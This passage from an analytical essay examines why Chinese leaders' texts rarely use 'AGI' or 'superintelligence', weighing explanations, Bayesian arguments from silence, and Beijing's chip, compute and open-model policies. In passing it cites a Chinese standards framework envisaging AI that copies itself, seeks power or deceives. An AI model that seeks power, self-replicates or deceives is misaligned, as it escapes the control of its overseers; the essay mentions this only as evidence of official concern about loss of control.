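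Laws in all three places mostly don't use the terms, so the larger difference is in what senior politicians say. Chan reports that Biden administration officials saw AGI as a contest with China like the race to the atomic bomb. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Xi's major speeches and the Politburo's readouts contain no comparable statements about either racing to build AGI or banning superintelligence.

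### Plans and the need for tasks

Chinese state plans may seldom use the terms because they assign tasks to ministries and provinces, and a province can do little about a machine that nobody knows how to build. The "AI+" opinions, which set adoption targets, fit this explanation well. If it were the main reason, the terms would be missing from plans but could appear freely in speeches and articles, which don't assign tasks.

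The industry ministry did once make "AGI" a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces, according to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate. The projects aimed to build data centres with just 1,024 processors by 2025, so officials evidently applied the term to ordinary construction work.

State plans do, however, include technologies that don't exist yet. The Party's recommendations for the 2026 five-year plan name nuclear fusion among the industries of the future, though no power station runs on it. The difference may be that engineers agree on what a fusion reactor has to do and can report a hotter or longer-lasting plasma each year. Superintelligence has no agreed design or accepted measure of progress, and this lack of milestones is a better reason for leaving it out than its being hypothetical.

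This does not explain the speeches and readouts. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's message to the Politburo, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the readout of the April 2025 study session omitted generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents, as well as AGI and superintelligence. Chinese companies were already selling chatbots by then, so the omission of AGI does not by itself show disbelief in it. Texts at this level are often so abstract that they name hardly any particular kind of AI.

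### Chan's three reasons

Kyle Chan explains Beijing's apparent lack of interest in AGI by what people in China believe about the technology.

Chan's first reason is uncertainty about how fast AI will progress and whether present methods can lead to AGI at all. American executives have offered very short timelines. In February 2026, for example, Mustafa Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The closest Chinese equivalent Chan mentions is a DeepSeek researcher's warning that AI could take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years.

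Chan also finds little belief in China that the first country to reach AGI would win everything. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a meeting at Tsinghua University that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can rapidly copy it and sometimes improve on it, and gave electric cars as an example. This is a good reason not to race but a poor one for leaving out the term, since a country that plans to come second still has to say what it wants to copy. The plan also assumes that followers can stay close to the leader. If the first AGI improved itself as quickly as Wu Yongming hopes, they might never see the method they meant to copy.

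Chan's last reason is that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than as a break in human history. The "AI+" programme resembles the "Internet+" programme of 2015, and Chan remarks that nobody "won" the internet. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached a similar view in DigiChina's forum. Loke thinks Beijing expects to compete with the United States by adopting AI rather than by racing to an "elusive" AGI, and traces this expectation to a principle Xi introduced in 2020, that economic value should guide research.

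This is the most convincing of the three explanations because it accounts for what the documents contain as well as what they omit. But much of Chan's evidence about officials' beliefs comes from official texts. Treating the omission of AGI from those texts as proof of disbelief would be circular, since disbelief is supposed to explain the omission. The independent evidence comes mostly from people in companies, who may see things differently from the Politburo. Johanna Costigan drew the opposite conclusion from the same April 2025 speech, in which Xi called for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in research. Costigan thought policymakers tacitly favoured AGI as long as it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

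Adopting AI in industry may also help China develop general AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems helps China's "march to general AI". Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), describes a similar route in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. A model with a body would repeatedly act in the world and modify itself based on the results. If Zhang is right, a programme that puts AI into factories could also produce the experience such a model needs, even if the officials who run it only want to lower production costs.

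Chan's article dates from February 2026. A month later, the five-year plan put 通用人工智能 into a national text, and in July Xi asked for measures against loss of control. Neither proves that leaders now expect AGI soon, but their beliefs can change faster than their plans, so Chan's explanation fits the documents up to 2025 better than later ones.

### Words that suggest a mind

Drafters may dislike the words because strong AI suggests consciousness and superintelligence sounds like science fiction, and they can use general AI instead. If so, general AI should appear where strong AI might have been expected, as it does in the 2023 Politburo readout and the five-year plan.

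The terms do appear in People's Daily. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, wrote there that the field was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", according to ChinaTalk. The newspaper also used 超级人工智能 in the headline of its interview with Zeng Yi, so editors have no general ban on the terms. They are still awkward in a plan, because thousands of officials have to apply its wording without further explanation, whereas an interview guest can explain what superintelligence means.

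This explains well why state documents seldom use "strong AI", a term the state can drop without losing anything. It explains the rarity of "superintelligence" less well, because human-level general AI is a different thing and no other official noun covers superintelligence. Drafters can write about a thing without naming it, as Xi's question about machines that begin to think shows, so a distaste for the noun doesn't explain why the five-year plan has no instructions for ministries on what to do if machines surpass people in general.

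### Technology as a human tool

Official Marxism may be another reason. It holds that labour made human beings what they are and that machines are only products of labour, so the idea of a machine that surpasses its makers in everything is awkward for a Party text. Neither Chan nor the specialists in DigiChina's forum propose this explanation, but Wen insists in a Qiushi commentary that technology remain a human tool, which makes the explanation worth considering.

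Doctrine should have its strongest effect in the theory journal Qiushi. Yet two months before Wen's article, Qiushi printed Yu Xiaohui's description of AI as a future "symbiotic partner" that was already superhuman in some fields. In its 2024 framework, the standards committee went further and accepted that AI might become self-aware and seek power. Since both texts were published with these ideas in them, doctrine presumably does not forbid them.

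Marxism also gives officials a word for the danger, since 异化 (alienation) describes losing control of a superintelligence fairly well. A strict Marxist might write about the subject more than other people do, under a different name. Doctrine therefore explains official writers' preference for the word "tool" much better than it explains their avoidance of "superintelligence". It explains the rarity of "general AI" even less well, since Tan Tieniu presented general AI to legislators as the goal of the whole field without any apparent ideological trouble.

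### What foreigners might conclude

Chinese diplomats have two reasons to be wary of the subject. If Beijing named superintelligence as a goal, Washington might take that as proof of a race and tighten its export controls. Dwelling on the dangers might also strengthen the case for a slowdown that leaves China behind.

The foreign ministry's public remarks fit both worries. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked about the global AI race in June 2026, the spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". In September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for companies to slow down, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

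It is less clear which fear Guo meant. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security, and according to a headline on the Chinese army's news site, the ministry objected to an AI 威胁叙事 ("threat narrative"). That phrase could refer to the idea that AI threatens people or that China threatens America. Xi had asked for measures against loss of control only two months earlier, so Guo can hardly have been rejecting all warnings about AI. Guo may have been objecting to warnings that come with a demand for China to fall behind.

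If diplomacy were the main cause, texts for foreigners should use the terms less often than texts for Chinese officials. The evidence is mixed. Xi's speech to an international audience in Shanghai used none of the terms, while the five-year plan mentions general AI. But foreign analysts also read five-year plans closely, and the "AI+" opinions, which instruct Chinese officials, leave general AI out of their goals and their sections on applications and models.

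Chinese companies' public statements further weaken the explanation that Beijing avoids the terms so as not to alarm Americans. Officials with that aim should have worried more about the head of Alibaba promising super AI in a speech in Hangzhou than about a term in a plan, yet Huanqiu praised the speech. Gao Wen's People's Daily article even called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses official restraint, such as Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition", as diplomatic rhetoric. That may be true of what leaders tell foreigners, but it doesn't explain why they say so little on the subject to their own bureaucracy.

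### Waiting for approved wording

State documents may seldom use the terms because nobody has approved a phrase. If officials are waiting for approval, a new term should appear first in journals and interviews, then in advisory texts, and last in leaders' speeches. The term "general AI" roughly followed this path, from a box of research topics in 2017 to the Politburo in 2023 and a five-year plan in 2026.

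On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "super intelligence" (超级智能) sounded much better than "artificial intelligence" and asked other countries to adopt the term, the Chinese news site Guancha reported. After a state visit later that week, the American summary of the results used the new term, and a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry for its view.

The spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected 美方的提法, "the American side's wording". Here 提法 may mean set wording or simply a name. The spokesperson also suggested that countries could discuss the matter further and seek consensus. In the Chinese text of the answer, the only term used for the technology itself was 人工智能. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) translated 提法 as "choice of the term".

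The two governments had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue's Chinese name, as given by the Hong Kong China News Agency, contains 人工智能. On 16 November, seven weeks after Trump's order, Mao Ning still said 人工智能 when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains (China News Service printed the exchange).

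A spokesperson without permission to adopt a new term would have given the same answer, and so would a government that saw no reason to rename a technology because the American president preferred another name. The episode also concerned a name for all AI, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would use 超级智能 for machines that surpass people.

Procedure can explain a delay, but it doesn't explain why nobody asked for approval sooner. Scientists at a state-backed institute included superintelligence in their principles in 2019, so the leadership had seven years to settle on a phrase. Leaders have adopted other phrases faster. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in DigiChina's forum that Xi took "global public good" from texts such as the scientists' Venice statement, which was only seven months old when Xi spoke in April 2025. Xi may have drawn on those texts less than Singer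 thinks, because Chinese leaders had used the phrase for Covid vaccines in 2020. He also applied it to AI itself, whereas the Venice statement applied it to AI safety. If leaders can adopt and adapt a phrase they like this quickly, they probably had some other reason for not wanting to use "superintelligence".

Trump's order may further delay the use of 超级智能 in state documents. Until September, a Chinese drafter could treat it as a technical term. A drafter who uses it now may seem to be following Washington, and readers may not know whether it means a future machine or any AI at all. The order also makes word counts less reliable, since a search for 超级智能 on the foreign ministry's website will return the reporter's question of 26 September about American terminology.

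### Hidden plans

The last possible explanation is that Beijing keeps the word "superintelligence" out of public texts because it is pursuing the technology in secret, but Chan finds evidence against this. A government doing so would presumably also keep general AI out of those texts and discourage other people from discussing the subject. Yet state-run institutes in Beijing and Chongqing have general AI in their names, and the University of Science and Technology of China has opened an AGI research centre. Yan Junjie, the founder of the model developer MiniMax, talks publicly about his company's route to AGI, and early in 2026 he was invited to a meeting with Premier Li Qiang.

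Chan adds that a government with something to hide would probably try to stop company leaders from using the term so often. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a sudden silence can reveal a secret, so such a government would have reason to let Chinese companies keep talking. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

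But the same censor would have little reason to remove the word from state plans. A vague clause, like the one on general AI in the five-year plan, reveals nothing about a secret laboratory, whereas leaving the subject out made foreign analysts curious.

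## What the absence does and does not show

People who say that China's leaders don't believe in superintelligence (超级智能) often argue from silence, inferring that something doesn't exist because a source doesn't mention it. Everyone uses such arguments, despite their bad reputation in philosophy. For example, if a colleague's car isn't in its usual parking space, it is reasonable to conclude that the colleague is out.

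### When silence is evidence

*Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) argues that it is reasonable to infer from missing evidence that something did not exist or happen only when that evidence was highly expected. It discusses two cases. In the early 1930s, an archaeologist reported that her excavation at Et-Tell in Palestine, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, had found nothing significant from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many scholars concluded that the conquest of Ai in the Book of Joshua had never happened. A town leaves walls and broken pots behind, so their absence was informative. A gap in the fossil record is less reliable evidence. The coelacanth, an ancient fish, disappears from the record 66 million years ago, and biologists believed it extinct until people found living ones in the twentieth century.

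The philosopher Timothy McGrew broke this condition into three questions, which Milstead sets out in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. If the thing were true, how likely is it that the author would have noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is it that they would have recorded it? If they recorded it, how likely is it that the record would have survived and reached us? Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough estimate of how likely a mention would be if the thing were true. If each is 0.9, someone who began 50% confident that the thing is untrue would be 79% confident after finding no mention. If each is 0.67, their confidence would rise to less than 60%, so the argument is weak even though each step is fairly likely.

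If a Chinese state document doesn't mention superintelligence, what that shows depends on whether the drafters knew about the subject, whether they had reason to mention it in that kind of text, and whether the text is public and complete. The first condition was largely met by 2026, since scientists had been briefing officials for years. As for the second, drafters would have no reason to mention superintelligence in a data law and some reason to in a plan that lists future technologies, and they could hardly avoid it in an order telling ministries to build it. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because leaders settle much of their policy internally and the army doesn't publish its plans.

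Readouts are weaker evidence still. Outsiders know what Zheng Nanning and the leaders said at the Politburo's April 2025 study session only through Xinhua's summary. Milstead's main example is similar. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who had read it and doesn't report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. J. B. Lightfoot objected that Cassels was inferring Papias's silence from Eusebius's, so a historian has to ask the three questions about both men. If each of those six steps has a probability of 0.9, confidence rises from 50% to only 68%.

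### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The figures here are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates. Let H be the hypothesis that China's leaders plan around superintelligence, meaning that they expect it and make major decisions accordingly. Let S be the silence of a state document on the subject. Then

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

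Suppose someone starts with a 0.30 probability for H, that the leaders plan around superintelligence. If they do, the document still has a 0.60 chance of omitting the word, because drafters have other reasons to leave it out. If they don't, the chance is 0.95. The omission therefore lowers the probability of H to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.665), or about 0.21.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 governments, 300 plan around superintelligence. Of those 300, 180 do not mention it, and neither do 665 of the other 700. So of the 845 governments that do not mention superintelligence, 180 (21%) are planning around it.

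If planners would stay silent only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.03 ÷ 0.695, or about 0.04. Two analysts can therefore agree that a plan omits the word and still reasonably reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about how openly a government with such plans would write.

The American record supports a figure well above 10%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of the Biden administration in which senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" that every move was meant to stop China from winning in AI, whatever they said in public. Most of this could not be learned from the administration's statutes.

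A mention would be stronger evidence than silence is. With the first set of figures, 40% of the planning governments would mention superintelligence but only 5% of the others would, so a single mention would raise the probability of planning from 0.30 to about 0.77. The mention would count only if it referred to future machines rather than to all AI, which is how Trump has recently begun using the word.

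#### Ten documents are not ten witnesses

An analyst with ten silent documents might apply the rule ten times. With the first set of figures, the probability would fall from 0.30 to about 0.004, or roughly one in 230.

That calculation treats the documents as independent. Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* discusses the same problem in a dispute over the empty tomb of Jesus. Peter Kirby argued there that silence from several writers strengthens an argument when it would be a strange coincidence for all of them to omit an event. A shared omission in Chinese state documents would not be a coincidence, because officials check their drafts against the leaders' texts and repeat the wording. If those texts leave out a word, the other documents will too, whatever their drafters believe.

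If nine of the ten documents followed the first, the probability stays at 0.21. If the ten reflect two separate decisions, one by a plan's drafters and one by Xi's speechwriters, it falls to about 0.15. Finding one document whose authors were free to choose their own words would be much more useful than counting more documents.

### The case that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had "quietly" become central to China's AI strategy. He reasoned that Beijing doesn't have to choose between inventing better AI and spreading existing AI through the economy. Adoption brings money and political legitimacy, and frontier research gives China a capability that no foreign government can cut off. On this view, a document full of adoption targets isn't evidence against an ambition to build AGI.

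Johnson traces that ambition through eight years of policy. At the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI, Xi told scientists to venture into the field's "uncharted zones" (无人区) and look for disruptive breakthroughs. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city and two national ministries, to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held general AI competitions in late 2023, and Anhui's drew more than 300 teams. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of general AI to work on, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson presents the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 as the point when this agenda became part of long-term national planning.

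The translator of the PLA Daily article on AGI and warfare objects that Johnson relies heavily on 通用人工智能 without dealing properly with its two meanings, and that much of the evidence fits general-purpose AI better. The objection is fair for several pieces of evidence. The two competitions were for applications, which entrants could build with existing models. Johnson also cites an industry ministry meeting that called for 通用大模型 ("general large models") alongside industry-specific ones. There 通用 only distinguishes a model like the one behind a chatbot from one made for a particular industry, such as steel.

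Johnson's treatment of silence is a deeper problem. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018 but holds that the speech presupposed the ambition anyway. If speeches support the theory whether or not they mention AGI, they cannot test it. Johnson also quotes the 2017 plan's line containing 通用人工智能, then writes two pages later that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. The article also cites Wu Yongming's remarks about superintelligence as evidence of what "the Party-state" believes, although Wu runs a private company.

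But the translator's objection does not show that the modest reading is right. An ambiguous word is weak evidence for either side, and some of Johnson's evidence does not depend on translation. For example, Zhu Songchun, who founded the institute in Beijing, has explained at length that he wants far more than versatile software.

Later events also gave Johnson's argument a little support. The Beijing city measures of 2023 had called for 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("explore new paths to general AI"). Five months after Johnson's article, the national five-year plan repeated this call almost character for character. Johnson had described local governments as testing grounds for an agenda that later moves to the national level, and this phrase seems to have followed that path. However, national planners may have adopted the phrase without the ambition behind it, and "explore" is a weak verb in both texts.

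### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke argue the opposite in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers think present methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership has not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether it wants AGI as the term is commonly understood. Its stated aims are economic, above all a move away from low-cost exports. They find no sign of a major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project.

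They also point to measures that would be odd in a country preparing to sprint towards AGI. A 2024 Party resolution proposed an oversight system for AI security and led to a law strengthening the rights of private business, which suggests looser state direction. In their view, American companies are racing each other to AGI and citing China to ward off regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, quotes an example from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose essay against AI safety regulation called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

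The point about motives explains why Americans hear so much about a race, but it doesn't show that China isn't in one, because a company can profit from a true claim. The evidence about advisers is more relevant, although The Wire China article dates from September 2025 and the opinions it describes could change quickly as models improve.

The Manhattan Project is also a demanding standard, by which the United States isn't racing either, since private companies lead its effort. China does have a good deal of state-backed research. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* uses scientists' statements, published research and government announcements to document work on several routes to general AI. It also finds that the government sponsors research on giving AI "values" to guide its learning. An earlier CSET report identified 30 Chinese institutions engaged in such research. These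 findings suggest that the state has some interest in general AI, but they describe scattered projects, which is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that nobody at the top is coordinating a race.

The most serious difficulty for Ó hÉigeartaigh is that he could not see into the defence sector, as he acknowledged in an earlier paper. A crash programme might well be military, as the Manhattan Project was. The army publishes so little that it would be almost equally likely to stay silent with or without a programme, so its silence barely changes the probability that one exists. The PLA Daily article shows that two military academics had thought seriously about AGI, but not whether anyone was building it.

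### What Beijing does

Actions can be better evidence than words because they are harder to fake. Chan suggested in February 2026 that a government sprinting towards AGI would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, bring the country's computing power under central control, and stop its companies from giving away their best models. Beijing was doing none of these, and Chan advised readers to take notice if that changed.

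#### Chips

At the time, Beijing was weighing imports of American chips against the growth of its own chip industry. If it had thought AGI was two years away, it would hardly have hesitated to import the chips.

By July the test was less informative. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what three specialists learned in China that summer and includes an analysis by Kristy Loke. Chinese practitioners judged Huawei's chips to be about two generations behind the leading ones, so the most advanced models still depended largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and which Chinese companies used through partners abroad. If the best laboratories can train overseas, keeping H200s out of China hinders them less than Chan assumes. A government could therefore keep the chips out to protect its own chip makers and still hope for AGI.

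#### Computing power

China is building a national computing network, but Chan says that the head of the country's data administration describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources. There was no sign that the state was taking data centres away from Alibaba or Tencent.

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate makes a similar point about 2024. China was estimated to have added more than a million AI chips that year, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went into small and often underused centres. The believer replies that American export controls prevented larger clusters. That may partly explain why the centres were small, but it doesn't explain why chips stood idle.

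The money was also spread thinly. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, about US$28 billion a year, for fields including chips, robots and biomanufacturing. Stargate, an American data-centre project, aimed to spend US$100 billion a year on computing power alone.

The state has since moved somewhat closer to the industry, though the changes do not amount to central control. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek, whose founder named AGI as the laboratory's goal, is now partly state-owned. But central and local governments are seeking shares in many start-ups, so the stake in DeepSeek may reflect ordinary industrial policy. Graylin and colleagues also expect the government to help decide which chip designers get capacity at the most advanced Chinese factories. Huawei's new system links up to 8,192 chips, far fewer than 100,000.

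#### Open models

The third indicator has changed the most. Chan found that Beijing was promoting open models, which anyone can download, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought this support was unlikely to fade soon. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on three unnamed people. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) adds that the talks also covered harsher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had increased Chinese concern.

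Laboratory leaders told Graylin the same month that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Graylin and colleagues offer three explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction would be narrower than a general move to closed models.

In October the government formally proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), where a foreign customer sends questions to a model running on the company's own computers. A company could therefore sell access to a model abroad while keeping the model itself in China, much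 as American companies sell access to their closed models.

The proposal fits Chan's description of a warning sign, but it has other explanations. China also restricts exports of technology for processing rare earths, so export controls alone don't show that a government expects superintelligence. A government may guard AI simply because it is valuable or has military uses. Suppose, again for illustration, that a government planning around superintelligence would propose such controls 80% of the time, and any other government with a strong AI industry 50% of the time. The proposal would then raise the probability in the worked example from 0.21 back to 0.30, its value before the silence was considered.

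#### What the tests can detect

Chan's tests detect a sprint but are much less useful for detecting what a government believes about superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence in 2045 and one that doubted it would ever arrive could both patiently build their own chip industry, let companies share their models for now and fund several lines of research.

American policy doesn't fully pass the tests either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that Washington has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Those sales don't fit a race, but governments pursue several aims at once, so one such action is weak evidence that nobody in the government wants a race.

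### Word, concept, concern and programme

The claims that Beijing doesn't use the word, has no idea of the thing, isn't worried about it and isn't trying to build it each need different evidence. Writers on this subject often treat the absence of the word as evidence for the other three.

The terms strong AI (强人工智能), superintelligence and super AI (超级人工智能) are nearly absent from the main texts of China's leaders, but general AI does appear there. Officials also know the word "superintelligence". The foreign ministry answered a question about it in September, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

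Chinese officials have the concept even where the terms are absent. Senior legislators heard about human-level AI in 2018, and the cybersecurity standards committee described AI that copies itself and seeks power in 2024. Xi's Shanghai speech is more ambiguous. In *Full text*, the official English version, Xi (2026) places AI in a line of inventions with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which supports Chan's view that Beijing sees it as one more general-purpose technology. But moments later he asks a question about "thinking machines", which suggests that he also sees AI as different from those earlier inventions.

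Chinese industry also has a concept of AGI, although it may be more modest than the American one. ChinaTalk criticises Western observers for treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory interested in AGI. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally understand AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several.

**No concern.** This is also false, though the concern may not go very deep. Xi has asked for measures against loss of control, and a leading safety researcher at the Shanghai conference joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo and Graylin disagree about how much has changed in practice. Triolo sees a major shift and a growing network of institutions that test advanced models. Graylin found that regulators still focus mainly on political content and that loss of control is largely missing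 from the laboratories' priorities. Both may be right, since the institutions that study a danger are seldom the ones that license products. A rule requiring companies to test for self-copying or deception before release would be much stronger evidence of concern than more speeches.

China has state-funded research on general AI, but the public record contains no sign of a national crash programme to build superintelligence. Beijing's actions on chips and computing power up to the summer of 2026 make a large civilian programme unlikely. The evidence doesn't exclude a secret military one. A small military programme would be hard to detect from outside, but a large one would have to get the many chips that frontier training needs from somewhere.

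The evidence also doesn't show what Beijing will do next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the belief in a race becomes widespread. Most of the evidence that China wasn't racing dates from before the export proposal of October 2026.
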